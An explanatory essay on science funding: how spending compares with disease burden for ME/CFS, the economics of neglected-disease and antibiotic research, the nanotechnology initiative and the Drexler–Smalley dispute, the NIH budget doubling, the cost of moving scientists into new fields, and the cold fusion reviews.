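Safety researchers need access to the technology, and the people who can provide it often work for the developer. The NRC spent between 83 and 86 per cent of its research contract money at national laboratories in each of the three years that the National Academies examined. Most of these laboratories belonged to the agency developing new reactors. The NRC had little choice, because the laboratories had the test facilities and the experts. But the arrangement was still safer than the AEC's, since the developer no longer controlled all the money for safety research. Researchers studying the ethics of genetics need much less equipment, while those studying nanomaterials need samples and may depend on companies to tell them what the materials contain.

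Safety research that can affect a programme is hard to keep independent of it. A failed cooling test could delay dozens of reactors, so Shaw had a strong reason to control what researchers published. An article on genetic privacy was very unlikely to stop anyone from sequencing DNA, so the genome project's managers could leave its authors alone. The genome grantees' freedom is therefore weak evidence that a set-aside would protect researchers whose results threatened the main programme. A better safeguard would be to have an outside body choose the projects and publish the results, and to require regulators to explain publicly how they have responded.

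The genome project funded ethical, legal and social research through a separate grant programme, so outsiders could check for relabelling fairly easily. The total for nanotechnology safety research was much less reliable because it came from many agencies' own descriptions of their work.

A safety budget can pay for things other than research. For 1986, the Department of Energy planned to spend about $50 million on the safety of water-cooled reactors. Most of that was for shutting down the LOFT test reactor and for removing and analysing the damaged core at Three Mile Island. The analysis would teach engineers something about accidents, but much of the money was for cleaning up after old work.

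## Why do some diseases stay underfunded for decades?

Medicine has better data on neglect than most fields, because researchers can measure the harm from different diseases in a common unit and compare it with spending. Some diseases have received little funding relative to their harm for decades. NIH spends very little on ME/CFS, a disabling illness that often follows an infection. Drug companies avoid tropical diseases because most of the patients are poor, and antibiotics because doctors try to use new ones as little as possible.

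### Counting lost years of health

The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Health Organization developed. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. For a given country and year:

DALYs = years of life lost to early deaths + (people living with the disease × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 (no disability) to 1 (complete disability). Dying 30 years early adds 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a disease weighted 0.46 adds 4.6. Analysts can therefore compare a disease that mostly kills with one that mostly disables, although the weights depend on judgements about how bad each condition is to live with.

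Research spending per DALY varies enormously between diseases. In 2015 NIH spent nearly 160 times as much per DALY on AIDS as on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease associated with smoking. AIDS research got $3.1 billion, while COPD research got $118 million even though COPD caused six times the burden. *The relation between ME/CFS disease burden and research funding in the USA* (Mirin, Dimmock and Jason, 2020) quotes one explanation from Claiborne Johnston, a medical school dean: "we tend to underfund things where we blame the victim."

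### The shortfall for ME/CFS

People with ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome) have severe fatigue, pain and trouble thinking, and even slight exertion can make them worse. As many as three-quarters cannot work, and only about 5 per cent recover. Doctors have no laboratory test for the illness, and US regulators have approved no treatment. NIH left ME/CFS out when it compared its spending with the burden of 68 diseases in 2016, so Mirin and his colleagues calculated where it would have ranked.

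They estimated the number of patients from a 1999 study led by Jason himself, which found the illness in 0.42 per cent of adults, and added a lower rate for teenagers. They took a disability weight of 0.46 from Australian and Danish research, and estimated early deaths from three groups of patients with unusually high rates of cancer, heart disease and suicide. This produced 488,000 DALYs from disability and 226,000 from early death in 2013, or 714,000 in total. The disability figure implies about 1.06 million patients (488,000 divided by 0.46). Adjusting for population growth raised the total to 733,000 in 2017, about twice the US burden of HIV/AIDS.

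They then plotted NIH's funding for each disease against its US burden, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. This line corresponds to funding = a × burden^b, where a and b are constants. For ME/CFS, with a burden of 733,000 DALYs, the line gives $203 million. NIH spent $15 million on ME/CFS in 2017, about 7 per cent of that amount and the lowest share for any disease in the comparison.

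The inputs are weak, as Mirin and colleagues acknowledge. The *Report of NANDS Council Working Group for ME/CFS Research*, from advisers to NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), puts the number of American patients between 836,000 and 2.5 million. The patients in the mortality studies may also have been sicker than average. The table shows how much this matters if we keep the benchmark at $277 per DALY ($203 million divided by 733,000 DALYs). The last three rows are rough because the fitted line need not be exactly proportional to burden.

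| Assumption | DALYs in 2017 | Benchmark funding | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 733,000 | $203 million | 14-fold |
| Same number of patients, no early deaths | 501,000 | $139 million | 9-fold |
| 836,000 patients, no early deaths | 385,000 | $107 million | 7-fold |
| 2.5 million patients, early deaths in proportion | 1,683,000 | $466 million | 31-fold |

Even the most cautious row leaves a sevenfold gap, so uncertainty about the number of patients can't explain the shortfall.

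NIH's support has fallen since then. It reported spending $13 million on ME/CFS in 2024, less than 3 cents of every $100 in the $47.3 billion total given in the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. The $13 million figure may be too high. NIH does not expressly budget by disease and uses text-mining software to sort projects into overlapping categories, according to its *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026). Health Rising, a blog for patients, reports that the website ME/CFS Science checked the projects one by one and found only about $10 million for 2024 and $9.4 million for 2025. The 2025 figure is less than 5 per cent of the 2017 benchmark.

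### Is the science ready?

The benchmark shows what NIH typically spends on a disease with a given burden, which may not be the right amount. Sally Rockey and Carrie Wolinetz of NIH wrote in 2015 that the agency also considers scientific merit, scientific opportunity, the balance of its portfolio and its budget. A disease can do great harm and still give researchers little to work on, as with the invented greyleaf fungus, which nobody could grow in a laboratory.

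HIV/AIDS shows why burden alone would be a poor guide to funding. By the same measure, it gets about 14 times its benchmark. But its US burden is now fairly low partly because research led to effective drugs, so funding research strictly by burden would have cut the field's budget because it succeeded. The measure also ignores the much larger number of people with HIV in other countries. NIH may still spend too much on HIV, but the ratio alone can't show whether it does.

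ME/CFS looks difficult to study. Without a laboratory test, researchers cannot be sure that the patients in two studies have the same illness. But they need money to develop a test, so the lack of scientific opportunity partly results from low funding. At an NIH conference in 2019, leading researchers said the field was ready for more money, although they stood to benefit from it.

Evidence from grant reviews, which isn't just the researchers' own opinion, suggests that reviewers are not the main obstacle to funding ME/CFS research. Health Rising reports that ME/CFS applications succeeded at a roughly normal rate when its author last checked, although a special panel reviews them and may be more sympathetic than an ordinary one. NIH received only 10 to 19 applications a year from 2022 to 2025. If it funded one in six, 18 applications would produce three grants.

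Scientists have little reason to build a career in a field as small as ME/CFS research, so few enter it and few apply for grants. The disease also doesn't fit neatly into any of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. In 2017 NIH funded three ME/CFS research centres, which account for much of the rise in its funding for the disease from $5 million in 2013 to $15 million in 2017. Applications from individual scientists fell at about the same time, perhaps because the centres kept the few specialists busy. Mirin and colleagues want NIH to reserve money for ME/CFS grants so that newcomers have something to apply for.

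A field this small can also lose a large part of its funding by accident. In March 2025 NIH ended a grant of about $1.2 million to Columbia University's ME/CFS centre, as the university was losing $400 million in federal money, according to Fierce Biotech's *'It's just ugly'*. The grant was more than a tenth of NIH's spending on the disease. NIH later restored it, but the centre's work stopped for much of the year.

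### Going to Congress

Some patients' groups have won funding by persuading Congress. Congress gives NIH separate, mandatory funding for type 1 diabetes. Health Rising reports that Lyme disease once had about as little funding as ME/CFS, but campaigners won it its own line in the NIH budget in 2019, and Lyme and other tick-borne diseases received more than $200 million in federal money last year. The blog plausibly credits the campaign, but researchers also had a clearer problem to work on, because doctors know that a bacterium causes Lyme disease and can test for antibodies to it.

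Congress often encourages research without paying for it. A 2025 Senate bill "urged" a new medical research agency to invest in long Covid and related conditions, including ME/CFS, according to Health Rising (2025). Campaigners for people with POTS, a disorder that makes the heart race on standing, spent ten years trying to get a workshop and a report from NIH. They got both, but POTS still receives only about $2 million a year.

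ME/CFS campaigners may soon learn which kind of support they have. In 2024, NIH's neurology council approved a 148-page plan of research priorities for the disease but attached no money to it. The final budget law for 2026 required NIH to explain how it would carry out the plan. The patients' group Solve M.E. listed this requirement among its *Three Crucial ME/CFS Federal Budget Wins*. Campaigners then asked Congress for $50 million, about five times what NIH now spends on ME/CFS but only a quarter of the 2017 benchmark.

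Germany has already promised much more: €500 million from 2026 to 2036 for research on long Covid and other illnesses that follow infections, including ME/CFS, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Long-COVID research just got a big funding boost*. That averages about €50 million a year for the whole group. The pandemic had just given millions of people similar symptoms, so Germany's decision also fits the pattern of governments paying after a crisis.

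### Patients who cannot pay

Diseases of poor countries stay underfunded mainly because the patients have little money. This differs from the problem Arrow described, in which others benefit from research without paying for it, because a company can patent a drug for sleeping sickness. Suppose a drug costs $200 million to develop, and 100,000 people a year need it but can pay only $10 each. Even if the company reached every patient and the pills cost nothing to make, it would need 200 years to recover its money.

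Campaigners made this problem famous as the "10/90 gap", the claim that only 10 per cent of health research money goes to the diseases that cause 90 per cent of the world's ill health. The idea came from the independent, international Commission on Health Research for Development. In 1990 it estimated that about 5 per cent of research spending went to the health problems of developing countries, where 93 per cent of the world's preventable loss of life occurred.

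The slogan was effective but misleading. The estimate used spending from 1986, and people kept repeating the slogan long after research budgets had changed. It also implied that researchers were ignoring nearly all ill health in poor countries. Many people there die of heart disease, stroke and cancer, which rich countries study intensively. Those patients mostly need affordable access to existing treatments, while someone with sleeping sickness may need a drug that no company has tried to develop.

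The G-FINDER survey adds up what funders spend each year on developing new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests for diseases that mainly affect low- and middle-income countries. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts the total for 2023 at $4.17 billion, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. Much of the loss came in 2022, when funding fell by 10 per cent after adjusting for inflation. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) attributes that fall mostly to rising prices and suggests that funders link long-term grants to inflation.

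Even this money is unevenly spread. Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*, which covers an edition of the survey from about 2017, says that HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis together received more than 70 per cent of the funding. If their share were still 70 per cent in 2023, all the other diseases in the survey would have shared about $1.25 billion that year.

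The two donors in the headline were the US government and the Gates Foundation. Governments supplied 63 per cent of total funding in 2023, which Impact Global Health calls a record low, so the field now depends more on foundations and companies. A policy change by either donor could therefore leave tropical disease research short of money, as MacArthur's departure did to nuclear security groups, but on a much larger scale.

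Since about 2000, donors have given much of their money through product-development partnerships. These are nonprofits that raise public and charitable funds, choose promising compounds, and hire companies and universities to test and manufacture them. Grants cover the research, so the drug's price doesn't have to recover that cost. A drug company can contribute compounds and expertise without justifying the whole cost to its shareholders.

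The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), founded in 2003, is one of the best-known partnerships. For decades, doctors treated advanced sleeping sickness with an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. A safer drug combination followed, but it required hospital infusions. DNDi then took up fexinidazole, a compound that industry had abandoned, and developed it with the drug company Sanofi. European Pharmaceutical Review's *Pharma funding for neglected disease research hits record high* describes it as the first short, all-oral treatment for both stages of the disease.

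The partnership model provided organizations to run such projects, but it didn't create customers who could pay for the research. A partnership needs new grants for each drug, and it can only choose among diseases for which someone has found a promising compound. Bernard Pécoul, who led DNDi for many years, said that "we need more resources from a wider range of funders". He was also disappointed that governments showed little interest in a health research treaty that might have made them share the cost.

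### Drugs that doctors try not to use

Antibiotics have customers in rich countries, but a good new one can still lose money. Bacteria become resistant to drugs they are often exposed to, so doctors reserve a new antibiotic for infections that older ones can't cure. This keeps the drug effective for longer but reduces the company's sales. Cheap generics still work in most cases, and a patient who needs the new drug usually takes it for only a week or two.

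*Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research* (Wasan, Singh and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that a new antibiotic is worth between $486 million and $12 billion to society. For the company that develops it, the average net present value (expected income minus costs, with later amounts counted for less) is minus $50 million, compared with plus $1.15 billion for a new drug for muscles and joints. Most large drug companies have left the field, including Novartis and Sanofi in 2018, even though resistant infections caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Small and medium-sized developers now do 84 per cent of early antibiotic research.

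Governments can support antibiotics with "push" funding, which pays for research whether or not it succeeds, or with "pull" funding, which rewards a company for a successful drug. They have mostly chosen push funding. From 2010 to 2019, BARDA, the US agency for emergency medicines, awarded $959 million for antibiotic development, and its support for late-stage trials helped several new drugs gain approval.

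Achaogen, a small American company, shows the limits of funding only research. The Wellcome Trust, NIH and BARDA all helped to pay for the development of its antibiotic plazomicin, which US regulators approved in 2018. But nobody had arranged to pay for the drug once it was approved. Achaogen couldn't sell enough of it and went bankrupt the next year.

In an invented example, a company spends $100 million developing an antibiotic. After approval, it must spend $20 million a year on manufacturing, safety studies and sales staff, but sells only $10 million of the drug a year. The table covers the development period and ten years of sales, in millions of dollars, without discounting later amounts.

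| | No support | Push: government pays for development | Pull: government pays $25 million a year after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cost to the company | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Costs after approval | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Sales | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly payments | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Company's profit or loss | −200 | −100 | 50 |

Under push funding, the company gets its drug approved at no cost and then loses $10 million every year. Pull funding makes the drug profitable without encouraging the company to sell more of it than doctors should use. Pull funding costs the government more than push funding if the drug succeeds, but nothing if it fails.

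Pull funding also has weaknesses. The table assumes the company knows the drug will work. If the chance of approval were only 50%, the company could expect an average of $75 million after the development stage, less than the $100 million it had to spend first. The government would then have to offer larger payments or add a grant. Small companies may also be unable to borrow against a reward many years away. A sensible system would probably use push funding for early research and pull funding to keep approved drugs available.

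England has tried pull funding on a small scale. In 2022 its National Health Service began to pay a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however much doctors used them. England is too small a market to support a new drug alone, so other countries would have to pay their share. In the United States, members of Congress introduced a bill for much larger contracts in 2020, 2021 and 2023, but it failed each time. Legislators who support such contracts have to defend large payments for drugs that hospitals deliberately hold in reserve.

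## What happens when a large sum arrives?

Pull funding pays for one finished drug, but a government that announces a large budget for a whole field may not get the research it had in mind. Scientists in established subjects may take the money and continue much the same work, and those who want to change may need years to do it. A field's absorptive capacity (how much new money it can spend well) depends on its people, ideas, equipment and managers, and budgets can grow much faster than any of these.

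### Drexler's word and other people's research

In 1986 K. Eric Drexler, then a research affiliate at MIT, published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He called the machines molecular assemblers and used the word "nanotechnology" for what they would make possible. Assemblers would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that the molecules bonded where a designer wanted. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reports that Drexler expected assemblers to build almost anything without pollution but also warned that machines able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth.

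Drexler's book made the word "nanotechnology" popular. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, said that reading it in 1991 had started his work in the field. But scientists soon used the word in other ways. Garfinkel, a critic of Drexler's ideas, reported that the head of a Cornell laboratory used it for making very small devices with chip-making techniques, while a chemist at MIT used it for synthetic organic chemistry. Neither would have needed to change his research to apply for a nanotechnology grant.

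President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative on 21 January 2000. In December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which gave the existing programme a basis in law. Muehlhauser's survey for Open Philanthropy incorrectly dates the initiative to 2003 and credits Bush.

Clinton proposed raising federal spending on nanoscale science and engineering from $270 million in 2000 to $495 million in 2001 (Lane and Kalil, 2005). Clinton's initiative received $422 million in 2001, and Bush requested $847 million for 2004 (McCullagh, *Big Bucks for Small Technology*). If these figures count the same kinds of work, about 64 per cent of the initiative's first budget only matched what agencies had spent in 2000.

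This shows how a programme can look large from its first day without much new work. It doesn't prove relabelling, since a nanotechnology programme could reasonably include existing nanoscale research. The historian McCray writes that dozens of universities and companies then started nanotechnology programmes, and that California began a $55 million building for one in 2003. Outsiders can't easily tell from a new building whether the chemists inside have changed what they study.

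Most of the money went to chemistry and materials science. Nanotechnology products on sale in 2003 included sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers. Many members of Congress seem to have had something more like Drexler's machines in mind. One told the House that year that people would soon make materials and devices "atom by atom", according to The New Atlantis, and another spoke of "an age of self-replication".

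One version of the 2003 bill called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his idea, had technical merit. In the final version, Congress asked for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. Chemists had already achieved self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into a structure without a machine to position them. The New Atlantis, in an article sympathetic to Drexler, reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted approaching Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

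The National Research Council, which carried out the study, looked at molecular manufacturing anyway. It found that self-assembly could make simple devices and materials, but that nobody had demonstrated it for more complex ones. Drexler's organisation headlined its summary *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. Even so, Drexler's ideas remained marginal in nanotechnology, which he had helped to make famous.

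### Could molecular assemblers work?

Drexler and Smalley argued about this in Chemical & Engineering News on 1 December 2003, two days before the Act became law. Smalley had claimed in 2001 that an assembler would need tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, he said, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

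Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, and the atoms inside each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules in living cells, and they don't use fingers either.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that enzymes work only in water and that living things can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler's machines worked without water, he said, they would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

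Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Small conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together and hold them in place, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He pointed out that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods. Smalley finally objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list".

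Drexler made the better argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a device that Drexler hadn't designed. Smalley's last objection was stronger. Drexler had published detailed calculations but had no working assembler, and he admitted that building one would take several stages of engineering. But the lack of a working assembler didn't prove that one was impossible. A sensible funder could have refused to fund a molecular factory and still paid to test a few of the proposed reactions. A thousandth of the initiative's 2004 request would have provided about $850,000 for these tests.

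### Why Drexler was left out

Muehlhauser thinks doubts about feasibility may completely explain why molecular nanotechnology grew so slowly. He also suggests that its supporters made enemies by seeking popular attention before they had done much technical work and by being dismissive of mainstream chemistry. Chemists resented the publicity, and some wrongly believed it had brought the newcomers a lot of money. They responded by keeping the newcomers out of the profession's institutions and grants. Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this made a difference.

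There is some evidence for the claim about manners. MIT Technology Review describes a conference where more than 120 of the roughly 300 attendees came from universities or government laboratories, the people Drexler needed to persuade. He attacked his critics in his speech, which he began by recalling that Marvin Minsky, his MIT mentor and the co-author of *Perceptrons*, had recommended rudeness as a way to advance science.

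The evidence that publicity came first is more mixed. Drexler published a technical paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 1981, five years before his popular book *Engines of Creation*. But he didn't publish *Nanosystems*, his detailed technical book, until 1992, so for several years most people would have known the idea from the popular book.

Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology* (2004) that the leaders of a funding coalition defined the field to exclude his ideas because they feared that public worry about the dangers would threaten their grants. He was not a neutral judge, but Smalley did believe that talk of dangerous nanotechnology threatened public support. The lobbying against the study also fits Drexler's account.

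Doubts about feasibility probably explain most of the neglect before 2000, when there was no large federal programme to protect. They explain the change to the 2003 bill less well, because a study was a cheap way to settle them. Companies already selling nanotechnology had more to lose from being associated with self-copying machines than to gain from learning whether such machines were possible.

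Drexler may still have benefited from the programme. He told Smalley that current research in protein engineering, organic synthesis and several other areas was progress towards his goal. But he complained that separate science projects would never produce a working system unless someone planned how the parts would fit together. Congress had funded research at the scale of about a billionth of a metre, and scientists in many subjects already worked at that scale. To find out whether assemblers could work, Congress would have needed to specify a result, such as a machine that could reliably carry out a certain reaction.

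### The doubling of the NIH budget

NIH already had a large community of biomedical researchers to fund when its budget doubled, so it didn't have nanotechnology's problem of definition. Its difficulty was how fast the budget grew. A bipartisan group in Congress wanted to double it over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) describes what happened.

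NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. It grew by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, then hardly changed for two years. After the same adjustment, its budget was worth 10.9 per cent less in 2007 than in 2004.

The table shows applications for new projects under the R01, NIH's standard grant. The award values are not adjusted for inflation.

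| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 14,814 | 3,476 | 23.5% | $217,000 |
| 2003 | 18,738 | 4,526 | 24.2% | $345,000 |
| 2006 | 22,150 | 3,612 | 16.3% | $360,000 |
| 2007 | 20,651 | 3,961 | 19.2% | $383,000 |

In 2006 NIH made only 4 per cent more new awards than in 1997, although its budget had more than doubled. The average award was 66 per cent larger, and NIH received 50 per cent more applications. A scientist with a new project was therefore less likely to be funded in 2006 than in 1997.

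Applications kept rising after the money stopped growing because scientists who had hired staff during the boom risked having to close or shrink their laboratories. By 2007 scientists who won an award had submitted about two proposals to get it, and only 8.4 per cent of first submissions succeeded, down from 18.7 per cent ten years earlier. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest in a shorter article, *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, that this may also have made scientists more cautious, so that they chose manageable topics that reviewers were likely to approve.

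Competition for NIH grants is still severe. *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, Statecraft's interview with Mike Lauer, who oversaw the agency's external grants until 2025, puts the current success rate at 10 per cent.

### What it did to young researchers

Graduate students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates who work for a senior scientist) do most of the hands-on work in a biomedical laboratory. During the doubling, the number of postdocs grew quickly while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. The new postdocs then looked for permanent jobs just as funding stopped growing. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs got academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger group in the 2000s to get academic research jobs.

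However, the success rates don't show that NIH was unusually harsh on newcomers. Between 2003 and 2006, the rate fell from 20.5 to 14.7 per cent for scientists seeking their first NIH grant, and from 35.1 to 23.6 per cent for those who had already had one, a slightly larger proportional drop. But the experienced scientists were more likely to have a secure job, and many young researchers were not yet in a position to apply at all.

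Some of young scientists' problems began long before the doubling. The average age at which scientists received their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. The share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or younger fell from 22 per cent in 1980 to 3 per cent in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't blame the doubling for this long trend, but they note that NIH didn't use the extra money to reverse it.

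It is hard to say how much extra science the money produced, because nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at about the same rate after 1999, and biology and medicine didn't increase their share of American scientific articles between 1995 and 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen take this as a sign that a slower increase in funding might have achieved more. The evidence is fairly weak, since papers appear years after the grants that pay for them and a simple count ignores quality.

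### Why fast growth leads to a slump

A field that grows quickly will have to cut its recruitment later, even if its budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a formula that economists also use for investment in factories:

scientists this year = new scientists + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 per cent leave each year. It needs 50 new scientists a year to stay the same size. If it grows to 2,000, it will need 100 a year to stay there. The table shows how many it must recruit each year to reach 2,000 at different speeds.

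| Time taken to double | New scientists a year during growth | New scientists a year afterwards | Fall in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 271 | 100 | 63% |
| 10 years | 175 | 100 | 43% |
| 15 years | 143 | 100 | 30% |

All three plans produce a field of the same size, but the fastest leaves the field with training programmes and junior posts for nearly three times as many people as it then needs. The slump is worse if the budget also shrinks in real terms, as NIH's did.

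Rapid growth also costs more, because laboratories compete for the same few experts and pieces of equipment, and managers have less time to train people or check their work. Economists often assume that these extra costs rise with the square of the speed of growth. On that assumption, the extra costs of opening five laboratories in one year are 25 times those of opening one, but only five times if the openings are spread evenly over five years.

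Fast growth is sometimes better. During the Covid pandemic, saving a month justified a great deal of waste. A funder with more time could decide how large a field it wants to support permanently and grow steadily to that size. Freeman and Van Reenen also suggest adding a little to each grant for universities to save and spend on researchers when growth stops. That would have helped NIH's postdocs if universities had not spent the reserve while funding was still growing.

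### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Funders in a hurry can't wait for new scientists to finish their training, so they usually try to attract established ones from other fields. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates how much money this takes, using NIH's requests for applications. These requests invite proposals on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and typically set aside $2 million to $3 million. NIH issues them partly to help neglected areas. Thomas Insel, then head of the National Institute of Mental Health, said his institute used them to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected" (quoted in the paper's online appendix).

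Myers knew which scientists had applied to each call and which had not. He used a text-matching program to measure how close each scientist's earlier papers were to the call's topic. The program gives more weight to rare subjects. If two documents share two subjects and mention each equally often, a subject that appears in one paper in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to their similarity score as one that appears in one paper in 100.

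He then compared how strongly scientists responded to money and to closeness of topic, allowing for how many rivals they were likely to face. He found that a larger budget attracted only a few more applicants while a closer topic attracted many, so it would take a lot of money to make up for a small difference in topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on a scientist's decision as being at the 80th percentile.

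NIH would have to offer a scientist four times as much expected funding to get them to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. That implies initial expected funding of about $330,000 a year, close to the average new award in 2006.

One standard deviation is a small change. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next would be unusually similar to that work, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be of average similarity. The difference in similarity between those two choices is one standard deviation.

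Switching is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. Scientists who switch would also lose some of the value of what they already know, and many prefer their own subject. Myers's estimate may be too high for science in general. NIH staff told him that they used the calls to fill gaps, which scientists may have left because they disliked the topics. This matters less for neglected fields, which scientists may also avoid because they dislike the topics.

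Winning a grant changed what scientists studied. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes a comparison of applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

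Myers's similarity measure could also help funders detect relabelling. If grantees in a new programme describe their work with a new word but otherwise write about the same things as before, the score will be high. A high score wouldn't prove bad faith, since some may already have been working on the right problem, but a programme full of such grantees has probably not created much new research.

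### Persuading 100 researchers to switch

Myers estimates that a scientist would have to expect to receive about $4 million to change what they study by 30 per cent. Suppose a neglected field promises grants to 100 established biomedical researchers to get them to make this change. The grants would cost $400 million, which is 20 years of the field's budget if it now receives $20 million a year.

A competition would cost even more. If only one applicant in four wins, a $4 million grant is worth an average of $1 million to someone deciding whether to apply. A funder would have to offer $16 million per grant to raise that average to $4 million, so 100 grants, with 400 applicants, would cost $1.6 billion. This assumes that scientists care only about the average amount they can expect, but it shows why a guaranteed grant is a cheaper way to move people than a larger one they probably won't win.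 It also suggests that a single call for $2 million or $3 million won't bring many outsiders into a field such as ME/CFS research.

The field could spend less by looking for people whose work is already close to the topic, or by training newcomers. In the table, the $4 million comes from Myers and the other amounts are invented.

| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| 100 established researchers at $4 million each | $400 million |
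| 50 established researchers at $4 million each, and 50 who already work nearby at $1 million each | $250 million |
| 20 established researchers at $4 million each, and 80 newcomers on five-year fellowships at $100,000 a year | $120 million |

The third plan is the cheapest, but most of its researchers will have little experience for several years. It also requires enough senior scientists to train them, one for every four newcomers. Funders who expect to need results within two or three years would have to pay for more established researchers.

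These sums would all pay for research as well as for changing subject. Myers found that the scientists who apply for targeted grants tend to be more productive, which may more than make up for the cost of attracting them. But some of the 100 would probably return to their old subjects when the money ran out. To keep them, the field would have to offer further grants or permanent posts, so it should set aside part of its $400 million for this.

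The $4 million estimate may be too high for subjects that need little special equipment. A computer scientist who moves into AI safety, where grants grew quickly in 2026, can often keep the same tools and many of the same methods. Some would move for much less, especially if they already wanted to, but competing offers from AI companies could make others far more expensive to recruit.

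## When were funders right to refuse?

Before spending hundreds of millions of dollars to bring scientists into a neglected field, a funder needs some reason to think others were wrong to stay away. Cold fusion is a better guide to this than neural networks or messenger RNA, because those both eventually worked. Funders refused to back cold fusion on a large scale in 1989, some paid for careful experiments decades later, and nobody has confirmed the original claim.

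### Fusion in a jar

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. Their palladium electrode absorbed deuterium, and the cell gave off more heat than they could explain chemically. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal, which would have made possible a cheap, almost unlimited source of energy.

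The equipment was so simple that scientists around the world tried to repeat the cold fusion experiment within hours. According to the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), a report for the US energy secretary, Americans had spent tens of millions of dollars on such experiments by November. In July, a Utah state panel conditionally approved spending $4.5 million on the university's programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tentative OK for Cold Fusion Funds*.

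Most of the attempts failed. In *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports*, Greco (2021) counts 13 of 18 experiments that did not report excess heat. Most of the positive results came from open cells, where a small error could look like excess heat. The current splits heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the escaping gases carry away power equal to 1.527 volts times the current. In a cell that runs at 5 volts and 1 amp, and so draws 5 watts, about 1.53 watts should leave with the gas and 3.47 watts should appear as heat. If a tenth of the gas recombines inside the cell, it releases an extra 0.15 watts, which an experimenter who assumes that all the gas escaped will report as excess heat.

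The missing radiation was a bigger problem. Fusion that produced 1 watt of heat would make about a trillion atoms of helium or tritium every second, but Pons and Fleischmann reported a billion times too few neutrons to account for the heat they claimed. Their claim also conflicted with theory. Deuterium atoms in palladium are at least 0.17 nanometres apart, more than twice as far as in a molecule of deuterium gas, and would have to come thousands of times closer to fuse.

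The board's panel recommended against any special programme or research centre, but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for carefully focused experiments. It also admitted it could not disprove every claim. Supporters said the effect came and went for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failed experiment as a cell that happened not to work.

### A second review

In late 2003 a group of cold fusion researchers asked the US Department of Energy to review the evidence again. The department's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) summarises the opinions of 18 scientists, nine of whom also heard a day of presentations. The reviewers split about evenly on whether cold fusion cells produced excess power. Two-thirds of those who commented on the evidence for nuclear reactions found it inconclusive, and one found it convincing.

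Most reviewers, including some who believed in the excess power, said that researchers could not repeat the effect reliably and that it had not grown in over a decade of work. Many also complained of poor experiments and documentation. Universities, companies and governments in several countries had paid for research during those years, so a lack of money can't fully explain the lack of progress.

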